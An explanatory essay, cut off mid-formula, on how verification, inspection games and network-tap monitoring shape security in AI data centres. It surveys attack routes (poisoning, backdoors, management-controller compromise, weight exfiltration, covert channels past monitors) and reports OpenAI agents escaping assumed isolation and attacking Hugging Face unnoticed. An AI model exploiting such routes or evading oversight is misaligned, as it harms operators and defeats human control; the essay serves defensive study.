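# How verification and inspection change security equilibria in AI infrastructure

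## What verification and security equilibrium mean in AI infrastructure

AI infrastructure is the hardware, firmware, software and data links that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it sits in data centres. Verification means producing evidence that lets one party judge whether another party's claim about such a system is true. For example, an owner might claim that a server runs certain software, or an operator might claim that it has not trained a model it promised not to train. Governments may want such evidence before they sign an agreement limiting AI. Companies want it for the chips and code they buy, and customers want it before they hand over their data.

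More checking often improves security, but how much it helps depends on how everyone responds. Attackers notice where inspectors look and go elsewhere. Inspectors may have little reason to look hard, and their equipment is one more thing to break into. A security equilibrium is a pattern of attacking, defending and checking in which no party gains by changing only its own behaviour. The question is when verification moves a system to a safer equilibrium, when it moves it to a worse one, and when it leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

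### From the gateway to the weights

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft analysis of where an AI data centre is open to attack. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computing environment into four zones: an access zone facing the outside world, a computing zone where models train and run, a storage zone, and a management zone from which administrators control the rest. It mostly maps data pathways, the routes by which data, model weights, code or commands enter, leave or move within the system. It leaves the site perimeter, the building and its power and cooling to a separate effort.

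A customer's request first reaches the AI gateway, which routes it to a server and returns the answer. Without breaking in, an attacker can collect the model's answers to many ordinary queries and train a cheaper imitation on them, an attack known as distillation. An attacker can also plant instructions in text the model will read, to make it disclose private information. Next to the gateway, data transfer nodes move datasets in and out at high speed, and they can bring in datasets that an attacker has poisoned at the source. Some developers also train one model across several sites, and an attacker may be able to intercept or alter traffic on the fibre links between them.

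Engineers call all this north–south traffic. East–west traffic, which stays inside the building, is much larger because the accelerators (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic) exchange partial results throughout a training run. Security standards were mostly developed for north–south traffic. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, found that the usual inspection points do not exist in the networks that join accelerators. This is a problem because an intruder who escapes from a virtual machine into the computer underneath may be able to read a neighbour's training data or tamper with model weights from there.

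The accelerators also have weaknesses. If nobody clears a chip's memory after a job, the next tenant may read the data left behind. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which attackers corrupted the memory of graphics processors and sharply reduced the accuracy of the models running on them. Even without an attack, some defective chips pass factory tests and silently return false results. A verifier who finds that a computation does not match its declared result therefore has to consider that the cause might be a bad chip rather than cheating.

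Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a separate processor that lets administrators monitor the machine, restart it and update its firmware remotely. The controller sits on its own network and works whether or not the main operating system does. An attacker who takes it over can change how the server starts up and can move from there into the server itself. FAI treats the management network as a multiplier because it reaches everything, so one compromise there can cascade across a cluster. Malicious code in the firmware below the operating system can survive a full reinstallation and even a new disk, and it runs before most security software has started.

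Software packages also come from outside. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, through a malicious dependency named torchtriton, a piece of outside code that the framework relied on. Such an attack gets through even a well-guarded gateway because the operator itself downloads the package.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Long training runs save them at intervals as checkpoints so that a hardware failure does not waste weeks of work, but each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. The defender's one real advantage here is the size of the weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that frontier weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and they are hard to move out unseen. It also warns of routes that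 no wiring diagram shows, such as electromagnetic emissions from which an attacker may infer an encryption key.

The size of a model's weights does not protect them from an attacker who alters them in place. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Performance tests tend to reveal sabotage but may miss subversion. Subversion can also take little effort. The paper cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A check on outgoing traffic could work perfectly and still not detect this kind of attack.

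### What counts as verification

Verification is a judgement about whether a party is keeping its obligations, and inspection is one of several sources of evidence for it. An inspection is a check, such as a site visit, a code review or a sampled audit, that uses some of the checker's resources and may or may not take place. For example, the IAEA, the international nuclear watchdog, sends inspectors to sites, but it also relies on surveillance, satellite images and samples of nuclear material to judge whether a country is keeping its obligations.

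An audit is more formal. NIST's glossary defines it as a "systematic, independent and documented process" and allows for internal audits, which an organisation runs on itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing more narrowly, as rigorous verification by third parties with deep access to non-public information. So someone who knows only that a company has been audited can't tell who did the audit or what information they saw.

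Monitoring is continuous observation through logs, traffic records and alarms. Guo and Tomlinson want much more of it, arguing that traditional audits take snapshots of systems that now change all the time. Verification also requires someone to compare the logs with a claim.

Attestation is a device's cryptographically signed report of its identity and the software it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, from trust, which is a choice somebody else makes about that system. This distinction is useful well beyond attestation, because evidence bears on whether a system is trustworthy, but people can choose to trust it without any evidence.

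People easily take claims of isolation on trust. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation led by the evaluator METR, reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were meant to be isolated from one another but communicated through a shared software repository that did not keep its users apart. It also reports that about 700 of them went on to attack the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents' isolation had been assumed without accounting for the repository as a data pathway. OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was under way, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

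### Who wants what

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) borrows two terms from computer security. The prover is the party whose system is under examination, and the verifier is the party that must be convinced. Honest and dishonest provers both want the verifier to believe them, at low cost and without losing their secrets, which makes the problem hard. In *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the verifier, or inspector, aims first to deter violations. If one happens anyway, the inspector wants to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability.

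*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes network taps, devices that fingerprint the traffic on a link. Because the prover and the verifier can't simply trust each other's equipment, the paper sets two requirements for the taps. The prover must not be able to smuggle significant amounts of information past them, and the verifier must not be able to use them to extract the prover's proprietary information.

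The roles of attacker and defender are distinct from those of prover and verifier. The attacker wants to steal, alter or disrupt something at an acceptable risk. The defender wants to limit its losses without spending more than the protection is worth. In a treaty between rival states, the verifier mainly suspects the prover, so the prover and the attacker may be the same party. When a developer buys servers, the vendor is the prover, but the attacker may be a stranger who tampered with the servers in transit, so the vendor can make a false claim in good faith.

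Even a verifier that detects every violation changes little if violators face no consequences. Baker and colleagues distinguish verification from enforcement, and they note that the IAEA mostly refers apparent violations to states, which decide how to respond.

### Equilibrium in a small table

Suppose an operator has promised not to run a certain kind of training, and an inspector may or may not visit. The operator gains 4 points by cheating but receives a 10-point penalty if caught. The inspector loses 3 points by visiting and gains 2 by catching a cheat. The numbers are invented, but the structure follows the standard inspection game described in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025). In each cell, the operator's payoff comes first.

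| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator cheats** | −6, −1 | 4, 0 |
| **Operator complies** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

The inspector does better by staying away whatever the operator does, since 0 is higher than both −1 and −3. Knowing this, the operator cheats. Neither can gain by changing only its own choice, so the top right cell is an equilibrium. The penalty of 10 would be enough to deter cheating if the operator expected an inspection, but the operator doesn't expect one.

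This is an unverified equilibrium, meaning one that holds when nobody checks or when checks do not change anyone's best choice. If a law now required the inspector to visit every time, but visits uncovered cheating only one time in ten, the average penalty would be 1 point. Cheating would still be worth 3, so the operator would keep cheating and the equilibrium would remain unverified, despite the visits and reports.

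An equilibrium can be good even without verification. An operator with nothing to gain from cheating will comply even when no one is checking, so inspecting it provides reassurance at most.

Making inspection less burdensome can break the pattern. If a visit takes 1 point from the inspector instead of 3, catching a cheat leaves the inspector 1 point ahead, while visiting an honest operator leaves the inspector 1 point behind. No cell of the table is then stable. If the operator cheats, the inspector does better by visiting, but if the inspector visits, the operator does better by complying. Once the operator complies, the inspector does better by staying home, which gives the operator a reason to cheat again. In equilibrium, both sides therefore choose their moves at random.

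The table leaves out the harm that cheating does to everyone else. When the operator cheats and nobody inspects, the inspector's payoff is zero, the same as when the operator complies. Real incentives can be similar. IAPS argues that private firms are likely to underinvest in security because they do not bear the full costs of a breach. An equilibrium describes what the parties will do, so the resulting damage has to be calculated separately.

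### Security rises, falls or stays as it was

That calculation has to cover the whole system. The natural measure is expected loss, which is the probability of each kind of successful attack multiplied by the damage it would do, summed over all the routes an attacker might take. Checking one part of a data centre can make that part much safer while reducing the total expected loss only slightly.

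In another invented example, an attacker wants a set of weights whose theft would do $500 million of damage, and it will make one attempt by the route most likely to succeed. It has a 20% chance of success through the gateway and a 15% chance through the management network. It picks the gateway, so the expected loss is $100 million. The defender then installs a thorough check at the gateway, which cuts the chance of success there to 2%.

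The attacker switches to the management network, so the expected loss falls by only a quarter, from $100 million to $75 million, even though the gateway itself is ten times as secure. If the management network had offered the attacker a 20% chance from the start, the loss would have stayed at $100 million. If the new inspection device had a flaw that gave the attacker a 25% chance, the loss would have risen to $125 million. The defender adds the same check in all three cases, but its effect depends on the attacker's next-best route and whether the check opens a new one.

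Baker and colleagues apply similar reasoning to treaties. A cheat who wants to minimise the risk of detection will target the part of the verification regime least likely to catch them, so the whole regime is only as likely to catch them as its weakest part. However, they caution that a patient cheat might commit violations in several places at once, each too small to stand out.

Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities, and which losses to include in the sum is open to dispute. The sum should include any harm that verification itself causes, for instance by exposing sensitive information to the verifier, as well as losses that fall on outsiders. An operator that counts only its own losses may value stolen weights at what it paid to train them and leave out any harm the thief does with them.

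## The inspection game: when checking deters violations

Once inspections became cheap enough in the table above, no cell was stable and both sides had to choose at random. A short calculation gives the probabilities they use and shows which changes to the game reduce violations. Increasing the penalty often does not reduce them.

### Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs

An operator decides whether to break a rule, and at the same time an inspector decides whether to inspect. The operator's payoff is 0 if it complies, *g* if it commits a violation that goes undetected, and −*F* if the inspector catches the violation. Inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff by *c* and detects an existing violation with probability *d*. Catching a violation raises the inspector's payoff by *b*.

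Suppose the inspector inspects with probability *p*. A violation then ends in a catch with probability *pd*, so on average it earns the operator

(1 − *pd*)*g* − *pdF* = *g* − *pd*(*g* + *F*).

If this is above zero the operator always violates, and if it is below zero the operator never does. (Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary: it cheats only when it expects to get away with it.) The operator is willing to mix only when the expression is exactly zero, which requires

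*p* = *g* / (*d*(*g* + *F*)).

If the operator violates with probability *q*, an inspection brings the inspector *qdb* on average and costs *c*. The inspector is willing to mix only when these are equal, so

*q* = *c* / (*db*).

The inspection rate depends on the operator's gains and penalties, not on the inspector's own costs and rewards, because it has to keep the operator indifferent between complying and violating. Otherwise the operator would always choose one or the other. For the same reason, the violation rate depends on the inspector's costs and rewards rather than the operator's gains and penalties.

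Take *g* = 10, *F* = 40, *c* = 1, *d* = 0.5 and *b* = 20. The inspection rate is 10 / (0.5 × 50) = 0.4, and the violation rate is 1 / (0.5 × 20) = 0.1. Over a hundred periods, the operator violates ten times on average, and the inspector catches two of those violations.

Raising the penalty *F* to 90 halves the inspection rate to 0.2 but doesn't reduce the violation rate, which stays at 0.1. Over a hundred periods, the inspector catches only one violation and misses nine.

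| Change to the worked case | Inspection rate *p* | Violation rate *q* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Penalty *F* rises from 40 to 90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gain *g* rises from 10 to 20 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Inspection cost *c* falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Value of a catch *b* rises from 20 to 40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Detection probability *d* rises from 0.5 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Of the changes in the table, only a better detection method lowers both rates. In this model, halving the cost of checking a server's firmware prevents more tampering than doubling the fine.

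### Two ways for inspection to fail

Both formulas give probabilities, so neither can exceed 1. When one of them would, the mixed equilibrium disappears and the operator violates every time.

If *db* is less than *c*, a visit costs more than its expected benefit, even when the inspector is certain that the operator is violating. The inspector therefore never inspects, and the operator always violates, however large the penalty. This happened in the first version of the small table, where a catch was worth 2 and a visit cost 3. In the worked case, it happens once an inspection costs more than 10. Checks that are both laborious and unreliable are the most likely to fail this way, because they combine a high *c* with a low *d*. Taking servers apart to look for altered components could easily be a check of this kind.

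The other failure occurs when *d* is below *g* / (*g* + *F*), where even constant inspection doesn't deter violations. The threshold in the worked case is 10/50, or 0.2. If inspections find violations only one time in ten, an operator inspected in every period still earns 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5 from violating, so it always violates. The inspector earns 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 from each visit, so it always inspects. This regime prevents no violations, though its regular visits and steady catches make it look vigorous from the outside.

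Avenhaus derives the same threshold for an arms control treaty, in a model where inspections are free. A state complies only if the chance of detection exceeds its gain from a violation divided by the sum of that gain and the sanction. The threshold rises as the gain grows relative to the sanction. If a violation is worth $900 million and being caught would cost the violator $100 million, inspections deter it only if the chance of detection is above 90%.

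A heavier penalty does reduce violations in this second case. If *d* stays at 0.1 and *F* rises from 40 to 140, the threshold drops to about 0.07, so constant inspection would now deter violations. The players return to mixing, with an inspection rate of 0.67 and a violation rate of 0.5, down from 1. Raising the penalty further reduces inspections but not violations.

### Do penalties deter in practice?

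The political scientist George Tsebelis challenged Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime in a 1990 article, *Penalty has no impact on crime*. In Becker's model, a criminal weighs the gain from a crime against the probability and severity of punishment. Becker treated the probability of detection as fixed, so a heavier penalty deters crime. In Tsebelis's model, the police respond to heavier penalties by inspecting less, which cancels out the deterrent effect.

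The argument had some appeal because it could explain why many field studies, as Rauhut (2009) notes in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, had failed to find that harsher punishment reduces crime. But other field studies did find an effect, and in the field it is hard to tell whether a change in crime came from the penalty, the police or something else.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, studied the question in a laboratory at the University of Leipzig. Their 196 subjects first earned money in a quiz, then played 30 periods in groups of four that were reshuffled each period. Each group had two potential thieves and two inspectors. A potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to check one person's decision and received 10 for finding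 a theft. The punishment was 6 points in 15 of the periods and 25 in the other 15, and the second experiment reversed the order of the two levels.

A caught thief kept the 5 points, so the net loss *F* was 1 under the light punishment and 20 under the heavy one. With perfect detection, the formulas predict that the heavier punishment reduces inspection from 83% to 20% and leaves theft at 50%.

Across the 5,880 decisions, inspection fell when the punishment rose, but by less than the theory predicts. Theft also fell, although the theory predicts no change. Under the light punishment, people inspected less than the predicted 83% of the time, and thieves stole more than the predicted half of the time. Under the heavy punishment, people inspected more than the predicted 20% of the time, and theft dropped below half. The thieves responded sensibly to the inspectors' behaviour, but the inspectors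 did not adjust far enough. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are only boundedly rational, meaning that they follow their incentives but learn and calculate imperfectly.

I would be cautious about applying this experiment to AI infrastructure. Fifteen rounds with changing partners give a person little chance to learn how often the other side cheats or checks. A regulator and a data centre operator may deal with each other for years, which leaves more time for inspectors to ease off. The experiment did support the half of Tsebelis's claim that matters most here, that inspection goes down when penalties go up.

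Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, applies the same reasoning to inspectors. If each party's incentives affect only the other party's behaviour, then better rewards for inspectors should reduce crime without making inspections more frequent, as in the row of the table where *b* doubles.

If the inspecting party keeps the fine, theory predicts that a larger fine will reduce violations, because it raises *b* as well as *F*. Bonuses for good behaviour are predicted to increase violations. If the inspector in the worked case has to pay the operator 2 points whenever an inspection finds nothing, inspecting becomes less attractive, and the violation rate that keeps the inspector indifferent rises from 0.1 to about 0.27.

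Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, tested fines and bonuses in an experiment where subjects played workers, who chose high or low effort, and employers, who could inspect them. They found that fines did deter non-compliance. Their briefing on the experiment, *Inducing Good Behaviour*, reports that bonuses did not make people work harder, and that workers and employers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses. Employers gained from the fines, but workers earned less than they did without them.

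Rewards did better in another experiment, in which Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues let employers decide whether to punish or reward after seeing how a round had gone. Punishments and rewards reduced shirking equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection, but rewards worked better when employers could use them without inspecting. Unlike a bonus that an employer must pay after a clean inspection, a reward that the employer is free to withhold does not make inspecting more expensive.

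### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

In the mixed equilibrium, the inspector pays for visits and still suffers violations. If we take *b* to be the damage that detection prevents, the inspector loses 20 from an undetected violation and nothing from a detected one. At a violation rate of 0.1, an inspector who doesn't visit loses 2 on average. An inspector who visits also loses 2 on average: 1 for the visit and 1 in expected damage, which the visit has halved.

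If the inspector instead announces an inspection rate slightly above 0.4 and keeps to it whatever happens, the operator expects to lose slightly by violating, so it complies. The inspector then bears only the cost of its inspections, and its expected loss falls from 2 to about 0.4. The operator is no worse off, because its expected payoff is zero both here and in the mixed equilibrium.

The idea of an inspector who commits in advance comes from arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to studies of disarmament in the 1960s, and Michael Maschler analysed such an inspector in 1966. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves for a broader class of games that when the inspector commits to the inspection rate it would have used in the mixed equilibrium, the operator complies. At that rate the operator is indifferent between complying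 and violating, but if it violated, the inspector could make compliance the better choice by inspecting slightly more.

Commitment also restores Becker's view of penalties, because a regulator that can commit can safely use heavy fines to reduce inspections. Deterring violations costs *c* times the required inspection rate, so raising *F* from 40 to 90 cuts that cost from 0.4 to 0.2, and the operator still complies. A regulator that cannot commit also inspects less when fines rise, but violations continue.

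However, if the inspector announces 0.39 instead of 0.4, the operator gains by violating every time, and the inspector's expected loss rises to about 16.5. Since nobody knows an operator's gain exactly, a sensible inspector sets the rate somewhat higher. A rate of 0.5 adds only 0.1 per period to the inspector's expected loss and deters any operator whose gain is below about 13.3.

False alarms raise the required rate further, because operators who comply are sometimes penalized too. Suppose an inspection of an honest operator wrongly finds a violation one time in ten, perhaps because a defective chip returns a false result, and the operator then suffers the full penalty of 40. The inspection rate needed for deterrence rises from 0.4 to about 0.48. Avenhaus shows that when false alarms are possible and costly to both sides, full compliance is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Full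 compliance becomes an equilibrium if the inspector can credibly announce in advance how sensitive its test will be.

### Whether anyone should believe the announcement

Once an inspector has deterred all violations, its inspections find nothing, and it saves 1 point each time it secretly skips one. If the operator suspects this, the announcement no longer deters violations.

Maschler's inspector solves the problem by using a randomising device whose odds the operator can verify, which von Stengel describes as a roulette wheel. The inspector must carry out any inspection the wheel selects. A regulator could do something similar by publishing how it randomly selects sites and, afterwards, the visits it made. Restricting the budget to inspections also helps, because the inspector then saves nothing by skipping one.

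A fixed quota of inspections creates another problem if the operator can count them. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the operator loses four times as much from a detected violation as it gains from an undetected one. Suppose also that a detected violation does the inspector half as much harm as an undetected one. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability one sixth. Without commitment, the operator violates in the first period with probability two thirds, and the inspector's expected loss is two thirds of the damage from an undetected violation. With commitment, the operator complies in the first period and violates in the second only if the inspection has already been used, so the expected loss falls to one sixth of that damage. The remaining loss arises entirely because the operator knows when no inspections are left,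 so if a treaty allows a fixed number of inspections a year, inspectors should expect problems late in the year.

It is easier to count an inspector's visits than to measure how carefully the inspector looks. An inspector may keep to a rate of 0.4 but look less carefully, so that *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The operator's chance of being caught then halves to 0.1, and each violation earns it 5 on average, though records of the visits would still match the schedule. This weakness is worse when the inspected party pays the inspector, which is a problem of auditing and certification more than of scheduling.

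Public transport in Munich illustrates the pressure on a committed inspector. In July 1997 the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. In the mixed equilibrium, fines exactly cover the cost of inspections. Avenhaus found that the actual inspection rate roughly matched the predicted rate, which is the fare divided by the fine. He attributed the revenue shortfall partly to inspections that were not truly random, since habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work.

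But an authority that successfully commits to an inspection rate should expect to lose money on its inspectors, because passengers buy tickets and there is nobody to fine. The treasurer cannot tell from the figures whether passengers are evading fares or being deterred from doing so. A finance department that looks only at inspection costs and fine income will want to cut inspections in either case, and if it does, the authority will no longer be committed to that rate.

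### An AI solver and its auditor

The players in this game can also be AI models. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two language models against each other in a version of it. One model, the solver, answers questions and may gain from giving a persuasive but wrong answer. The other, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answer. An incentive here means only that training makes a behaviour more likely, and the researchers do not assume that either model consciously weighs its rewards.

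Their mixed equilibrium has the same structure as the one above:

aligned rate = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

audit rate = solver's gain from misbehaving / (solver's reward for a good verdict − its reward for a bad one)

If false alarms cost nothing, the solver misbehaves at a rate equal to the cost of an audit divided by the reward for catching a bad answer. With perfect detection, this rate is *c* / (*db*). Punishing bad answers more harshly reduces auditing but does not change how often the solver misbehaves, as Tsebelis argued about criminals and police.

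Agarwal and colleagues add that learning systems may never settle at this equilibrium, because players who adjust gradually do not in general converge to it. They therefore let a controller change the rewards during training. It tried each of eight sets of rewards for a while and favoured those that had produced good outcomes on problems outside the training set. Correct answers that the auditor left alone scored highest, wrong answers that it missed scored lowest, and caught errors and refusals to answer scored in between.

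In the experiment, the solver and the auditor were both copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for programming. The solver wrote a program or abstained. The auditor then wrote a single test meant to expose a bug, or abstained. Training ran for 80 rounds, and the two took turns learning within each round.

With the adaptive rewards, the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The share ended at 60.8% with a simple fixed reward for correctness, 59.8% with a richer fixed set of rewards, and 62.2% when the solver trained alone. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, this share was 56.75% with the adaptive rewards and 84% with the simple fixed reward.

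Much of the improvement came from the solver learning to decline problems it would probably have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer the validation problems it had declined, 86% of its answers failed, compared with 58% across all validation problems. On LiveCodeBench it abstained so often that its overall score on the researchers' own measure of value fell below the untrained model's. The researchers trained each variant only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

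The run with the richer fixed rewards is the most relevant to inspection. Partway through, its auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time, and most of the solver's errors went unchallenged. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become common enough to remove the auditor's incentive to look. The inspection game works this way, but the explanation fits the numbers only loosely. About six in ten of the solver's samples on held-out problems were still wrong at the end, so an auditor with a worthwhile reward for catching errors should have had reason to keep checking. Writing a test that exposes a particular bug is hard, so the auditor may instead have been in the position where *db* is below *c* and inspection is never worthwhile.

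Agarwal and colleagues propose a form of commitment in which a judge would review every answer the auditor flags and a random fraction of the rest, whatever the auditor does. An error found in the random review would count against both the solver and the auditor, so the auditor could not profit by staying silent. They did not test this protocol. Their analysis shows that random review works only if the solver's penalty is large enough relative to its gain and the judge condemns wrong answers sufficiently more often than right ones.

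### Several paths, one inspection budget

So far the operator has had only one way to violate. In a data centre, an attacker can choose among many data pathways, and inspecting one affects how attractive the others are.

Game theorists study this choice with Stackelberg security games. A defender commits to a randomised pattern of protection across several targets. The attacker observes the pattern, but not where the defender will be on a given day, and attacks the target where it expects to gain the most. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) reports that the US Federal Air Marshals, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to schedule patrols, saving the US government more than $100 million.

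Suppose two paths into a cluster are worth 10 and 6 to an attacker. An attack on an inspected path earns nothing, and the defender has one unit of inspection to divide between them. If it inspects the first path with probability *x*, an attack there earns 10(1 − *x*) on average, and an attack on the second earns 6*x*. Whenever one path offers more than the other, the defender can do better by moving some inspection towards it. The best split therefore makes them equal:

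10(1 − *x*) = 6*x*, so *x* = 0.625.

The defender inspects the first path with probability 0.625 and the second with probability 0.375, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 3.75 on either path. An even split would raise the attacker's best expected payoff to 5. Putting all the inspection on the more valuable path would raise it to 6, because the attacker would use the other path.

If there is also a third path, worth 5, that the defender cannot inspect, the attacker can always gain 5 there, so pushing the other paths below 5 achieves nothing. The network between accelerators, which lacks the usual inspection points, could be such a path. Holding the first path to 5 takes half a unit of inspection and holding the second to 5 takes a sixth, so inspection beyond two thirds of a unit has no further effect. The defender would do better to use the remaining third of a unit to make the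 third path inspectable. If that succeeded, one unit spread over all three paths would reduce the attacker's gain to about 4.29.

These figures assume that an attacker who fails loses nothing. If an attacker who is caught loses 40 instead, the formula from the single-path game gives an inspection rate of 0.2 for the path worth 10 and about 0.13 for the path worth 6, assuming perfect detection. A third of a unit is then enough to deter attacks on both. Whether an attacker can be penalised can therefore matter more than the size of the inspection budget. A foreign intelligence service may be beyond the reach of any penalty, but a company can lose its licence. Even the company, though, can still attack through the path that nobody can inspect.

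Kim and colleagues propose using these games to decide which training data to audit, which uses of a model to test most heavily and which models to trust with which tasks. They want the audits randomised, because an attacker who learns even part of a predictable schedule can work around it. A plan that works against an attacker who knows the defender's whole strategy should also work against real attackers, who will rarely know that much.

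Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. Its main difficulty is estimating the payoffs. An airport can roughly estimate what each terminal is worth to an attacker, but nobody has comparable figures for poisoned training data, and with wrong estimates, inspectors would check the wrong places. If the second path in the example were really worth 9 instead of 6, the split of 0.625 and 0.375 would give the attacker an expected payoff of about 5.6, compared with about 4.7 under the best split for the true values.

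### Card fraud after chip-and-PIN

British payment cards offer a test of displacement on a national scale. In the mid-2000s, banks replaced signatures in shops with a chip in the card and a four-digit code. This made stolen cards much harder to use at a till, but it did not protect telephone or online purchases, where the buyer only had to supply the numbers printed on the card.

Card fraud losses moved in the direction the model predicts, according to figures from APACS, then the UK payments trade association. Between 2004 and 2008, annual losses on lost and stolen cards more than halved. Losses on purchases made without the card present rose from about £150 million to nearly £330 million. Losses from counterfeit cards fell at first and then climbed above their 2004 level, as criminals copied the magnetic stripe and used the copies in countries whose terminals did not yet read chips. Total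 card fraud rose from about £505 million to about £610 million.

Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because online shopping grew quickly in the same years and made the unprotected path more valuable. Displacement alone also cannot explain the higher total in the simple model, because closing an attacker's best path never raises what the attacker can earn from the others. The fall in fraud with stolen cards and the rise in remote fraud fit displacement well, but we can't tell from the totals how many of the new remote frauds were committed by criminals whom chip-and-PIN had driven out of shops.

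## Monitoring and sampling the data links of an AI data centre

A developer that secretly trains or runs a model in a monitored data centre gains little until the results leave the building. The cables that leave it are therefore a natural place for a rival state to check. They also carry customers' conversations and company secrets, which no operator would let a foreign inspector read. Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to check this traffic without handing it over. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* fits the idea into a larger system for an agreement between rival powers such as the United States and China.

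### From the cable to the audit

A customer's question usually reaches the data centre encrypted. The operator's equipment decrypts it and sends it through a network tap to the servers, and the answer comes back the same way. To remove places where a sender could hide a message, the tap first overwrites the header fields that the sender can choose in each packet, such as port numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Engineers call a device that does this an active warden. For each group of packets, the tap then computes a hash commitment, which is a short fingerprint that fixes their content without revealing it.

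The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator, who is the prover here, keeps the traffic and a manifest of which questions and answers each hash covers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token, which is a word or part of a word. If two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The prover needs the manifest because nobody can reproduce a hash without exactly the same data.

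A hash hides its input only if there are too many possible inputs to try. Language models have vocabularies of about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every token in advance and identify the token in any packet that carried just one. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in a packet or hashing many packets together.

At any later time, the verifier can pick some of the stored hashes at random and challenge the prover to produce the data behind them. The data goes into an isolated auditing facility. In Cankaya's version, this facility is inside the prover's data centre, so nothing confidential leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The facility holds at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the hash and reruns the model to see whether it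 gives the recorded answer. Each set then looks for breaches of the agreement, such as the use of an unapproved model. If the verdicts match, both sides receive a minimal result, which may be only a list of the hashes checked.

The prover does not learn which records the verifier will choose until it can no longer change them. The software for detecting violations may also improve before the verifier checks the records, so a prover that cheats has to plan for tools that do not exist yet.

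A tap on the external links makes it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the building, though it does not stop the computation itself. Cankaya and colleagues accept that a few bits will always leak. A secret computation could therefore still be worth running if its whole result is a yes or a no.

### Watching the other side's devices

Neither side can simply trust a hashing chip that the other has built, because even a careful inspection can miss a malicious circuit. Researchers have hidden one by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

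The proposed solution relies on a passive optical splitter, which contains no chip and divides the light in one fibre between two others, so that both carry the same signal. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres together, and either side can check the result under a microscope. A splitter on the output of the verifier's hashing device gives the prover a copy of everything the device sends. Since the prover already has the traffic, it can compute the same hashes, compare them with the copy, and see anything the device has added.

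The verifier's device could still hide a message in the timing of its signal or in small variations of the light. The hashes therefore pass through a device belonging to the prover, which receives them and retransmits them on its own schedule. Because the prover could alter the hashes at this step, another splitter sends a copy of the final signal back to the verifier's device, which compares it with what it sent. Each side has to trust its own chips and the glass, but not the other side's chips.

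The random numbers that the tap writes into packet headers need similar care, because anyone who could choose them could use them to send messages. Each side's device commits to a number before it sees the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the tap combines them into one that is random as long as at least one side chose at random.

Monitoring covers only the tapped links. Guards, cameras and radio sensors are needed to ensure that there are no untapped links, and the taps themselves may give an attacker a way in.

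### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the records are violations and the verifier checks *n* of them at random. Each check finds a clean record with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

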